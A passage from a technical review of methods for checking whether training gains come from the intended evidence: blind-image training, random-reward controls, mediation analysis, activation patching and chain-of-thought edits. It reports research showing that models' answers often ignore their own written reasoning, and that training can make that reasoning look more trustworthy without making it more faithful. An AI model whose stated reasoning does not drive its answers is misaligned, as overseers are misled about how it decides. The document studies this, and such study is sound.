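Ye and colleagues made such a comparison using the test from the previous section, where a model must find a named point in a plot. For the 3-billion-parameter model, normal training on geometry raised pair accuracy by 1.8 points, while grey-canvas training lowered it by 2.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, normal training raised it by 3.5 points and grey-canvas training by 1.2, but only the 3.5-point gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The diagrams may therefore have taught the larger model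 a little about reading plots, even though blind training recovered most of its benchmark gain.

Training with real diagrams for 400 steps lowered the smaller model's pair accuracy from 45.5% to about 41%. In both runs, pair accuracy was slightly above its starting point after 100 steps and slightly below it after 200.

The benchmark score barely reflected how much the answers changed. In the first run, accuracy on the geometry problems was 43.1% at step 100 and 43.6% at step 400, but between those steps 137 of the 601 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

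The shorter blind runs suggest that the loss came from something other than what the model learned from the diagrams. Each of the three grey-canvas runs lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the original model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. Within these pairs, there were 40 plots that all three runs got wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. At least one run trained with real diagrams made 29 of those 39 errors too. The grey-canvas runs trained without diagrams, so errors this consistent must come from the rest of the training or from tendencies the original model already had.

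The 400-step runs had no blind counterpart. They also differed from the shorter runs in the problems used, the reward and whether training updated the vision component, so the cause of the larger loss is unclear.

### When guessing earns no reward

On this account, a model is likely to learn from images only if it needs them to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues tested this idea with the coordinate plots described earlier. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points and evaluated it on plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and reached 87.5% after 100.

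The blind run ended at 38.5% after 30 steps. Across four pairs of runs, the model trained with images led by an average of 35.4 points at that stage, and the gap hardly varied between pairs. On the geometry problems, blind training at this model size had recovered most of the gain.

Success rates in training explain the contrast. Without images, the original model got only 133 of 46,080 attempts right, or 0.3%. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. The training method compares five attempts at each question, so the correctness half has an effect only when some of the five are right and others wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of such a mixture is:

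*P*(mixture) = 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵

At *p* = 0.3%, this is about 1.5%. At *p* = 1/3, roughly the success rate at the start of training with images, it is 86%. The blind model therefore had very little to learn from.

One weakness of this comparison is that the blind model received far less reward, even though both runs used the same reward rule. It therefore missed useful practice of every kind as well as the images, and we can't tell from its failure which of these mattered.

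Ye and colleagues' most informative control avoids this problem. They kept the images in training but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer. By step 30, the models trained with and without captions were both earning nearly all of the available reward. When the researchers tested both with images alone, the model trained with captions had gained 12.0 points and the other 32.3. Being able to answer from the caption therefore removed almost two-thirds of the gain, even though the rewards were nearly equal.

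Developers can use this finding without replacing all their data. In 30-step runs, training on ordinary visual problems lowered accuracy on the 20-point plots by 1.0 percentage point. Training on a mixture with one-third coordinate plots raised it by 27.5 percentage points, and training on plots alone raised it by 33.0. On a broad set of held-out visual problems, the model scored 50.9% before training, 51.9% after the mixture and 41.9% after plots alone. Each condition had a single run, so the small differences are uncertain, but the mixture produced most of the gain on plots without reducing accuracy on the broad set.

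### Physics with every training image blacked out

The *SeePhys Pro* experiments show that choosing problems that need their images isn't enough to establish that a training gain comes from those images. Xiang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics problems that seemed to require their images. They trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on these problems with the images intact, and another with every image replaced by a black one. They then tested both copies on their four-version benchmark with all its images intact.

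| Qwen3-VL-4B | Problem in text only | Everything in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Normal training | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Blind training | 20.9% | 13.0% |

Blind training did slightly better than normal training on both versions. The gap between the versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training, which Xiang and colleagues read as a sign that training had not improved the use of images. Part of the growth is due to higher scores overall. The all-image score fell from 65% of the text-only score to 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training, so the model's relative weakness with images changed much less than the gap did.

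A problem that nobody could solve without its picture can still be useful for blind training. From many such problems, a model can learn which formulas tend to go with which situations, how large the answers usually are and how each type of question works. To test whether the blind gains came from the text, Xiang and colleagues deleted some or all of it from the training problems. On MathVerse, a mathematics test, the blind gain was about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and close to zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a school-level test, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one.

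Deleting one type of text at a time showed that the answer options were an important cue in mathematics. In physics, no single type accounted for the gain, and removing formulas, numbers or options usually reduced it without eliminating it.

These deletions show that blind training needs text, but they don't show that everything it teaches is a shortcut. A model that practises on incomplete physics problems may get better at choosing the right law and rearranging equations, and Xiang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on their benchmark to such skills. This gain would carry over to new problems, but it would be a mistake to report it as better vision.

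The results also varied between tests. To exclude formatting improvements, Xiang and colleagues measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved once 90% of its answers had the right format. On MMK12, it gained 21.2 points from normal training and 19.1 from blind training. On MathVerse, the figures were 9.6 and 3.9. Normal training was also clearly better for the 4-billion-parameter model on two outside physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. A researcher who used only one test could therefore have concluded either that the images were nearly useless or that they produced most of the gain.

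### Agents that have to look before they act

Zhang, Liao and colleagues found more encouraging results in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (October 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments, including FrozenLake and Sokoban. Success rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban, where it pushes a box to a target.

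An agent could achieve this by learning better sequences of moves without getting better at reading the scene. The researchers therefore asked it questions about still images, such as how many holes or boxes they contained. Accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points, although the training had never rewarded the agent for answering such questions. Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from the same environments did not improve accuracy.

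The researchers used classifiers that read the model's internal activations to find where it had changed. The later language layers had become more informative about the scene, but the output of the vision component had not consistently done so. The model also directed slightly more attention to the image. Adding a fixed boost to that attention in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement on the questions.

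This fits with the results from the coordinate plots, where training also left the vision component unchanged. An agent in a grid world sees a different layout each time and can rarely choose the right move without looking, so its reward probably depends on the images, which is often not the case in a geometry dataset. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't show whether the images caused the improvement, because both methods train on them. Training an agent on blank screens would be a more direct test. If it earned almost no reward, the experiment would also need a control like Ye and colleagues' captions, with a text description of the scene alongside the image.

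### Rewards decided by a coin flip

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the reward also provides evidence about which answers are right. Developers can remove that evidence by rewarding answers at random while leaving the questions and images unchanged.

In theory, a model should learn nothing from this. The usual method gives each answer an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it:

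*advantage* = (*reward* − *average reward in the group*) / *standard deviation of rewards in the group*

With a coin flip, the advantage averages zero for right and wrong answers alike. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checkers, give a more general formula for how much a faulty checker can teach:

*J* = 1 − *P*(wrong answer rewarded) − *P*(right answer not rewarded)

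A perfect checker has *J* = 1. A coin flip makes each kind of error half the time, so *J* = 0 and there should be no average improvement.

Yet Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test using random rewards, compared with 29.1 points using true rewards. By the logic of blind training, the model could have made about 74% of the gain from true rewards without any information about which answers were right.

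The result did not extend to every model or test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, but learned nothing at 50%, as the formula predicts.

### Clipping, memory or a strong model

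Shao and colleagues suggested that the gains came from *clipping*, a safeguard that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write solutions that resemble computer code, which may help it solve mathematics problems.

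Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping, and its accuracy could decline with clipping. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the main training term was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because under random rewards the main term averages out to zero over many updates, while a small bias from clipping could build up.

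Another explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already been trained on the test problems and their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of such memories in the trained Qwen model. As they trained it with deliberately incorrect rewards, it gave higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text, including the problems. A Llama model gave lower probability to both. The researchers could also raise or lower the Qwen model's performance on contaminated problems by adjusting particular parts of it, which is more direct evidence that memory contributes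 to the gain.

Memorization does not explain all of the improvement, even in Yan and colleagues' case for contamination. Accuracy still improved slightly on their control test, LiveMathBench, which has no known contamination. Accuracy on the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, so Yan and colleagues suggest that training helped the model lay out its solutions in a more standard way or use abilities it already had.

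Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models can benefit from random rewards because they already give mostly right answers. They define "damage" as the push towards right answers that true rewards would have given and random rewards fail to give. For a group of *G* answers of which *n* are right, the expected damage is:

*expected damage* = *n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which helps explain why training is steadier for a strong model. True rewards would have given a push of exactly *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, and random rewards cancel all of it on average, so a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula is also symmetric, so it gives 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are right. It can explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not where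 an improvement comes from.

Chen and colleagues' experiments further support their view. Random rewards raised a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before a run without clipping became unstable. The effect therefore isn't confined to Qwen models, though the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly. The Llama result is weaker evidence against the contamination account, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base model and the model whose outputs it was trained on.

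### Where the dispute stands

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues argue that none of these accounts is a complete explanation. They obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers a model could not have memorised from a published test. They also separated the strength of a model's answers from the properties of the model that learns from them.

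To do this, they took two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of its general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after training had begun on more specialised data. They recorded answers from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on identical copies. These are the average gains over 16 runs, in percentage points:

| Source of the answers | Earlier version trained | Later version trained |
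|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The +4.5 comes mostly from one of its 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The +13.7 doesn't depend so heavily on a single run. The best run in that group gained 43.5 points, about a fifth of the group's total.

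Mao and colleagues then removed the questions as well, replacing them with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the accuracy of a slightly later version of OLMo-2 on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics to learn from, so it may work by prompting the model to write in a way that random updates can sometimes strengthen.

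They conclude that the result depends on abilities the model already has but doesn't reliably use, and on prompt cues that bring them out. The best runs overstate how well the training works without information about correctness, because random updates push different runs in different directions and the researchers need the right answers to know which run came out best. Averaging over all runs avoids this problem.

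Memory of contaminated test problems could still explain much of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500, while unused ability explains the gains on fresh arithmetic. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi still treat the cause as an open question, partly because the original studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They recommend comparing results with those from random rewards and from rewards for format alone, testing more than one family of models, and using benchmarks published after the model's training data ends.

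The same control would work for honesty or safety training. If a reward model scores several answers to each question, a developer can shuffle the scores among those answers and repeat the training. The model being trained then receives the same set of rewards, but they no longer depend on which answer was honest. Any improvement that remains did not need the scores to match the answers. Mao and colleagues' results suggest running the shuffled version many times, since a single run could give almost any result.

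## Mediation analysis of internal states and stated reasoning

Blind training shows whether a gain needed the evidence, but not how the improved model reaches its answers. Suppose honesty training makes an assistant more accurate on questions about documents. The assistant may now check the document more often, or its answers may have improved regardless of whether it checks. Mediation analysis divides the gain between these two routes.

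A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. In this example, training is the cause, accuracy is the effect, and checking the document is the mediator. The mediator can also be an internal state (the numbers a model computes at one of its layers) or the *chain of thought* (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer).

### Direct and indirect effects

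*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the standard definitions. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it has its own effect on the disease. The drug's direct effect is how the disease would change if each patient received the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is how the disease would change if each patient received no drug but as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

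For training, let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the average accuracy of a model in state *a* whose mediator behaves as it would in state *b*, where each state is either "before" or "after" training. Then:

- total effect = *Y*(after, after) − *Y*(before, before)
- natural direct effect = *Y*(after, before) − *Y*(before, before)
- natural indirect effect = *Y*(before, after) − *Y*(before, before)

"Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had on each question, rather than a single value the experimenter fixes for all questions.

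Here are some invented numbers for the assistant:

| Invented example | Chance of checking | Accuracy without a check | Accuracy with a check | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| After training | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The total effect is 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18. With the trained model's accuracies and the old rate of checking, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, so the direct effect is 0.66 − 0.56 = 0.10. With the old accuracies and the new rate of checking, it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so the indirect effect is 0.64 − 0.56 = 0.08. Checking more often therefore produced 0.08 / 0.18 = 44% of the gain.

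The other 0.10 includes the effect of everything training changed except the rate of checking, so it is not necessarily a shortcut. A model that read the document more carefully after opening it would also have a larger direct effect. In this example, accuracy rose by the same amount with and without a check, which points to something other than reading, such as better recall. Choosing a different mediator, such as whether the model found the right passage, would divide the same gain differently.

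The two effects add up to the total here because a check adds 0.2 to the score both before and after training. If the trained model instead scored 0.9 with a check, a check would add 0.3 after training. The total effect would then be 0.25 and the direct effect 0.13, while the indirect effect would stay at 0.08. The remaining 0.04 is the 0.4 increase in the rate of checking times the 0.1 increase in what each check adds. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls this kind of remainder a mediated interactive effect.

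The share of the gain attributed to checking depends on whether the indirect effect includes the 0.04 interaction. The share is 32% without it and 48% with it. Pearl's general formula for the total effect subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, from after to before. That effect is −0.12 here, so the formula includes the interaction in the indirect part. Reporting the interaction separately is safest.

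### What the calculation assumes

The invented example depends on the assumption that accuracy is higher after a check because of the check. But if the model checks mainly on easy questions, accuracy will be higher after a check even if checking has no effect. Difficulty would then be a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), ruling this out requires that no hidden cause affect both treatment and outcome, or both mediator and outcome, once the analyst has accounted for the recorded background variables. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the same condition for treatment and mediator, along with a "cross-world" condition. That condition concerns what would happen to a treated patient if their mediator had the value it would have had without treatment. The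 cross-world condition is very hard to check in people, because it would mean testing the same patient both with and without the treatment.

Language models avoid much of this difficulty. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that an experimenter can run a model on the same text as often as needed, under any intervention. The paper studies gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. They could then keep the word "nurse" but set chosen neurons to the values they had with "man", which measures the indirect effect through those neurons.

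Because the experimenter sets the mediator, a hidden cause such as difficulty no longer determines it. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect in their experiments, which they call surprising for a non-linear system. They also found components that amplified or suppressed each other's effects, so each new case needs its own check for additivity.

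The remaining assumption is that the intervention has no side effects. Telling the assistant to check the document might also make it more cautious, and overwriting an internal state might disrupt later computations unrelated to the mediator.

### Copying an internal state from one run to another

The usual way to set an internal mediator is *activation patching*, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts:

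1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its internal states. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and one word with the recorded state from the first run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state carried enough information to change it. Researchers repeat the third step at many layers and positions.

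A well-chosen pair of prompts can also show what a state represents. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for either the calling code or the capital of the country a place was in. They copied the output of a small group of components from a calling-code prompt about a Canadian place into a capital-city prompt about an Italian one. The model then gave substantial probability to "Ottawa". Neither prompt had Ottawa as its answer, so the components must have carried something like "Canada". In one version of the experiment, copying this group made the capital of the first prompt's country the model's top answer more than 40% of the time.

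To study a gain, researchers keep the input the same and copy states between the base model and the trained model. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from the standard method because copying between models tests whether the trained model's state can reproduce the trained behaviour in the base model. This estimates an indirect effect of training through that state.

### Preference behaviour in the middle layers

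Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used this method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, and its instruction-tuned version. The test data were 80 pairs of responses from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, in which people had chosen one response and rejected the other. The outcome was a margin:

*margin* = log *P*(chosen response) − log *P*(rejected response)

Chaudhury replaced the base model's states with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. Replacing the middle layers' states raised it most, while replacing those of early and late layers had little effect. A regression designed to keep only the most useful predictors selected only layer 8.

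In control tests, copying the base model's own states back into it or inserting random noise barely changed the margin. When the two models' states were mixed, the effect grew with the tuned model's share. States from the tuned model's run on rejected responses lowered the margin. At layer 9, a simplified version of the states with four components worked as well as the full version (161.6 against 160.3).

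These controls make a programming error or a general disturbance a less likely explanation, but the result is still weak evidence for a "bottleneck" in the middle layers. When Chaudhury copied states in the other direction, from the base model into the tuned one, the margin barely changed. If the preference behaviour had to pass through one middle layer, replacing that layer's state should have disrupted the behaviour. The middle-layer states may be enough to produce the behaviour in the base model without being necessary for it in the tuned model.

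The small effect in late layers is also puzzling. Only the final output step remains after the last layer, so copying the complete state there should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. Either the patches covered less than the complete state, or the tuned model's own margin was not much higher than the base model's. In the second case, the large middle-layer effect would far exceed the gain it was supposed to explain. The regression's negative coefficient for layer 8 (−0.18) raises another doubt, because it means the predicted effect was smaller when the two models' states were further apart at that layer. The paper also calls the tuned model preference-tuned but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about preference training in particular.

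### What a location says about evidence

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether the gain comes from the intended evidence. A middle layer might encode the content of the request, a habit of writing politely, or a cue that the prompt looks like a test. Any of these could raise the margin on preferred responses.

A location doesn't show that the change works alone, either. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), the experiment crosses the early layers of a base model and a tuned one with the late layers of each, which gives four combinations. The outcome is how strongly the model favours the tuned model's next word over the base model's, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Zhou compares the effect of switching to the tuned late layers in two situations:

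*interaction* = *effect after tuned early layers* − *effect after base early layers*

This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented example.

| Tuned model | Effect after base early layers | Effect after tuned early layers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers work about as well with the base model's early layers as with OpenMath2's own. For the instruction-tuned models, more than two-thirds of the late-layer effect disappears without the tuned early layers. Researchers who patched only late layers inside the tuned model would have found a large effect in both cases and could have mistaken one for the other.

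The way a model learns a behaviour can affect this dependence even if the behaviour is the same. Zhou fine-tuned copies of two base models to produce identical responses, such as an answer in a particular format. One copy of each model received the requests in ordinary language, and the other in a made-up code. Learning the code raised the interaction by 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, although both copies followed the requests at least 99.8% of the time.

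Patching can transfer a gain without copying the part of the internal state that researchers understand. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a mathematically interpretable plane into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%.

Choosing positions in the prompt, as well as layers, brings the method closer to the evidence. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on judgements with known correct answers. One task was to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Several base models did badly, yet a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, could identify the true statements almost perfectly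 in every model. Post-training largely corrected the answers, so the models had learned to use information already present in their activations.

Laubrock then copied states between the models from before and after training, either at the words of the statement or at the words that followed it. By the middle layers, only the states after the statement transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, the statement's states contributed too, strongly in one of the four models tested. The early-layer results deserve more weight because, by the middle layers, the states at later words already contain much of the relevant information from the statement, so we should expect copying them to have a larger effect. Still, the results suggest that most of the gain came from how the models used the statement rather than how they represented it.

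That kind of gain can fail to generalise. In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a news text was by a person or an AI. The model improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it rated human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. These ratings matched the predictions of a probe trained on news texts in the base model. The training seems to have taught the model to answer from an existing internal feature that indicates AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats.

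### Editing the chain of thought

Written reasoning is an easier mediator to edit because it is text. Suppose a model writes "17 × 4 = 68, plus 5 is 73" before answering 73. Researchers can intervene in three main ways:

- *Truncate it.* Stop after "17 × 4 = 68" and ask for the answer. If the model still says 73, it did not need the last step in writing.
- *Corrupt it.* Insert a mistake or irrelevant text. If the answer never changes, it probably doesn't depend on that part.
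- *Edit an intermediate result.* Change 68 to 78. A model that continues from the written reasoning should answer 83.

As with swapping a document, the edit should produce a particular new answer if the model uses the reasoning, which makes this the most specific of these tests. But a model that answers 73 after the edit may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it and noticed the mistake.

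Early work used all of these ideas. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions in 2023 and checked whether models mentioned them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues truncated and corrupted reasoning the same year, and Paul and colleagues applied causal mediation to reasoning steps in 2024. The results were hard to interpret because, in free-form reasoning, it is often unclear which sentences matter or what answer an edit should produce.

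Somov and colleagues solved the second problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false criteria, and the grade is the weighted sum. In the others, it answers sub-questions before giving a verdict on a claim, writes a database query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short program line by line before giving the program's output. They then changed an entry in the intermediate result, such as one criterion from true to false, and asked the model for the final answer again.

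The table gives averages across the 12 open-weight models tested, which have 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The averages are calculated from the models' individual results. "Agreement" means that the model gives the answer implied by the intermediate result, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times |
|---|---|---|---|
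| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Tracing programs | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues mainly measure the gap between the first and last columns, which is about 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. They conclude that models use intermediate results as helpful context but do not reliably base their answers on them.

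The gap exaggerates the problem, though, because it can't be negative. The last column requires two successes and the first requires only one, so a model that makes random mistakes will show a gap even if the edit has no effect on how well it follows its own work. Comparing the first two columns avoids this. On that comparison, agreement fell only slightly in chemistry grading and rose in the table task. The evidence that models ignore the intermediate result is much stronger in program tracing and claim checking.

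The pattern is clearest in the largest model, Qwen3-235B, whose answers agreed with its own program traces 74% of the time but with edited traces only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could probably work out the output without the trace. As with false documents, whether ignoring an edited trace is a fault depends on the task. A model should follow a reviewer's deliberate correction, but it is right to return to the program when the trace contains a random error.

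Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. They may be less responsive to corrections, but the two kinds of edit also used different questions. Corrections were possible only on questions a model had got wrong, which are likely to be harder.

Some failures were simple miscalculations. Somov and colleagues tested this by having the model pass its intermediate result to a program that applied the rule. The gap then fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, but it was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B in chemistry grading. Adding the program is a good way to build a system whose answers reflect edits, but it gives a less clear diagnosis of the model, because the program both removes the need for calculation and stops the model from answering directly from the question. Either change could explain the improvement.

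### A gain in accuracy without a gain in following edits

Somov and colleagues also measured changes from training, using direct preference optimisation on pairs of responses to edited intermediate results. The preferred response followed the edit and the rejected one kept the old answer. These are the results for Qwen-3 8B:

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement before the edit | Agreement both times |
|---|---|---|---|
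| Grading chemistry answers | 30% → 30% | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% |
| Checking claims | 63% → 92% | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% |
| Checking statements against a table | 46% → 79% | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% |
| Tracing programs | 46% → 59% | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% |

In claim checking, accuracy rose by 29 points and the model's verdicts agreed with its own sub-answers 21 points more often, so its reasoning would have seemed more trustworthy to a reader. But the share of cases in which the model followed its sub-answers both before and after an edit fell by 2 points, even though the training had rewarded following edits. In chemistry grading, that share rose by 21 points while accuracy did not change.

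Stronger instructions could not replace training. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the intermediate result as the most reliable source raised agreement both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in claim checking.

The same method works for other statements in a chain of thought, such as the model's remark that it is probably being tested. The next section discusses that example.

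### Removing the concepts that reasoning and answer share

An answer can ignore edits to the written reasoning and still depend on the same internal information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for this information with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state into a small number of active features. They treat each feature as a concept. The test has four steps:

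1. Ask the model for an answer without any reasoning, and record which concepts are active where it gives the answer.
2. Have it reason first, and record the active concepts at the same point.
3. Find the concepts that are active both times.
4. Repeat the direct answer with those shared concepts subtracted from the state.

The measure is the drop in the probability of the model's answer:

*drop* = *P*(answer, state intact) − *P*(answer, shared concepts removed)

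Wang and colleagues applied it to five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. Their controls check whether removing any set of concepts would do the same damage.

| What they removed | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Large drop in most models and tasks |
| The same number of random concepts active in only one of the two runs | Close to zero |
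| Random concepts active only in the direct answer | Close to zero |
| Concepts active only in the direct answer, matched for the total size of the change | Close to zero |
| Shared concepts plus extra ones from the direct answer | Hardly more than shared concepts alone |
| The same number of the most strongly active concepts | Slightly larger drop than for shared concepts |

The size-matched control is the most important. Shared concepts may be the most active ones, so removing them would change the state more, and this control makes it unlikely that the larger change explains the effect. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the shared concepts only encoded the letter of the chosen option. Excluding features for the option letters left 99.7% of the effect.

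Concept overlap poorly predicted how much the concepts mattered. Questions with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average drop, where 50% would mean no relationship. So finding similar internal states during reasoning and answering is not enough to show that the answer depends on them.

The experiment gives good evidence that direct answers depend on concepts that are also active after reasoning, but much less evidence that the written reasoning causes the answer. The main ablation takes place in a run with no written reasoning, and both runs receive the same question, which could activate the shared concepts on its own. Removing the concepts after the model had reasoned gave similar results, but the question could have activated the concepts in that case too.

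Wang and colleagues also included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, to separate the benefits of reasoning from its faithfulness. This excludes all the questions on which reasoning changed the answer, and those are the only ones on which it could have improved accuracy.

Comparisons of this measure before and after training should also account for the model's confidence, because the drop can't be larger than the answer's original probability. If training raises that probability from 40% to 80%, the largest possible drop doubles, even if the model depends on the shared concepts as much as before. It helps to divide the drop by the drop from removing all the concepts active in the direct answer. On a set of logic questions, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B had average raw drops of 64 and 51 percentage points, but relative scores of 0.96 and 0.90.

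### States that never occur naturally

The most common objection to patching and ablation is that they create states the model would never produce. Late layers trained with one set of early layers receive input from a different set. As Zhou notes, earlier work found that this can activate normally dormant pathways, so a patch may produce a behaviour by a route the trained model never uses.

Copying a model's own state back into the same run, as Zhou and Chaudhury both did, catches programming errors but can't test for unnatural states, because the state doesn't change. Random noise shows that not every disturbance produces the effect, but this test is easy to pass because noise differs from a real state in so many ways. Removing or adding something of the same size, as Wang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

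Studies that use two models can run further checks. Zhou tested whether training had only rotated the internal coordinates, so that the same numbers meant different things in each model. Correcting for this changed the average interaction from 1.609 to 1.615. Laubrock measured how well the combined models predicted ordinary text, and tested them on factual statements on which both original models did equally well. If a combined model fails at something both originals can do, it is probably broken.

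Expressing the effect as a share of the difference between the two models also helps. If the base model scores 50%, the trained one 70% and the patched one 64%, the patch transferred 70% of the gain. A share above 100% or below zero means the patched model scores outside the range of the two originals, which is a reason to look for side effects. These checks make it less likely that the result is an artefact, but they don't make a combined model natural, a limit Zhou accepts.

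### When other components compensate

Removing a component may have little effect because another then performs the same function. A researcher could conclude that the removed component was unimportant, even though it produced the behaviour in every normal run.

As with the overlapping cues in TruthfulQA, the remedy is to remove components in groups as well as individually. Researchers can also insert a state into the base model to test whether it is enough to produce the gain, and replace it in the trained model to test whether the gain depends on it. If the state is sufficient but not necessary, as in Chaudhury's experiment, another route may also produce the gain. Wang and colleagues report that the shared concepts alone were largely enough to recover the answer, which supports their ablation result with evidence of sufficiency.

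In Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues removed concepts at one layer at a time, in separate runs. The drop was about half as large around layers 5 and 6 as in the first layer, and returned to its original size by the last. They suggest that later layers compensate for the removal and "repair" the link between reasoning and answer. But the pattern shows only that the answer is more sensitive at some layers than at others. To observe a repair, they would have to damage an early layer and track the recovery through the later ones.

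### Where to measure

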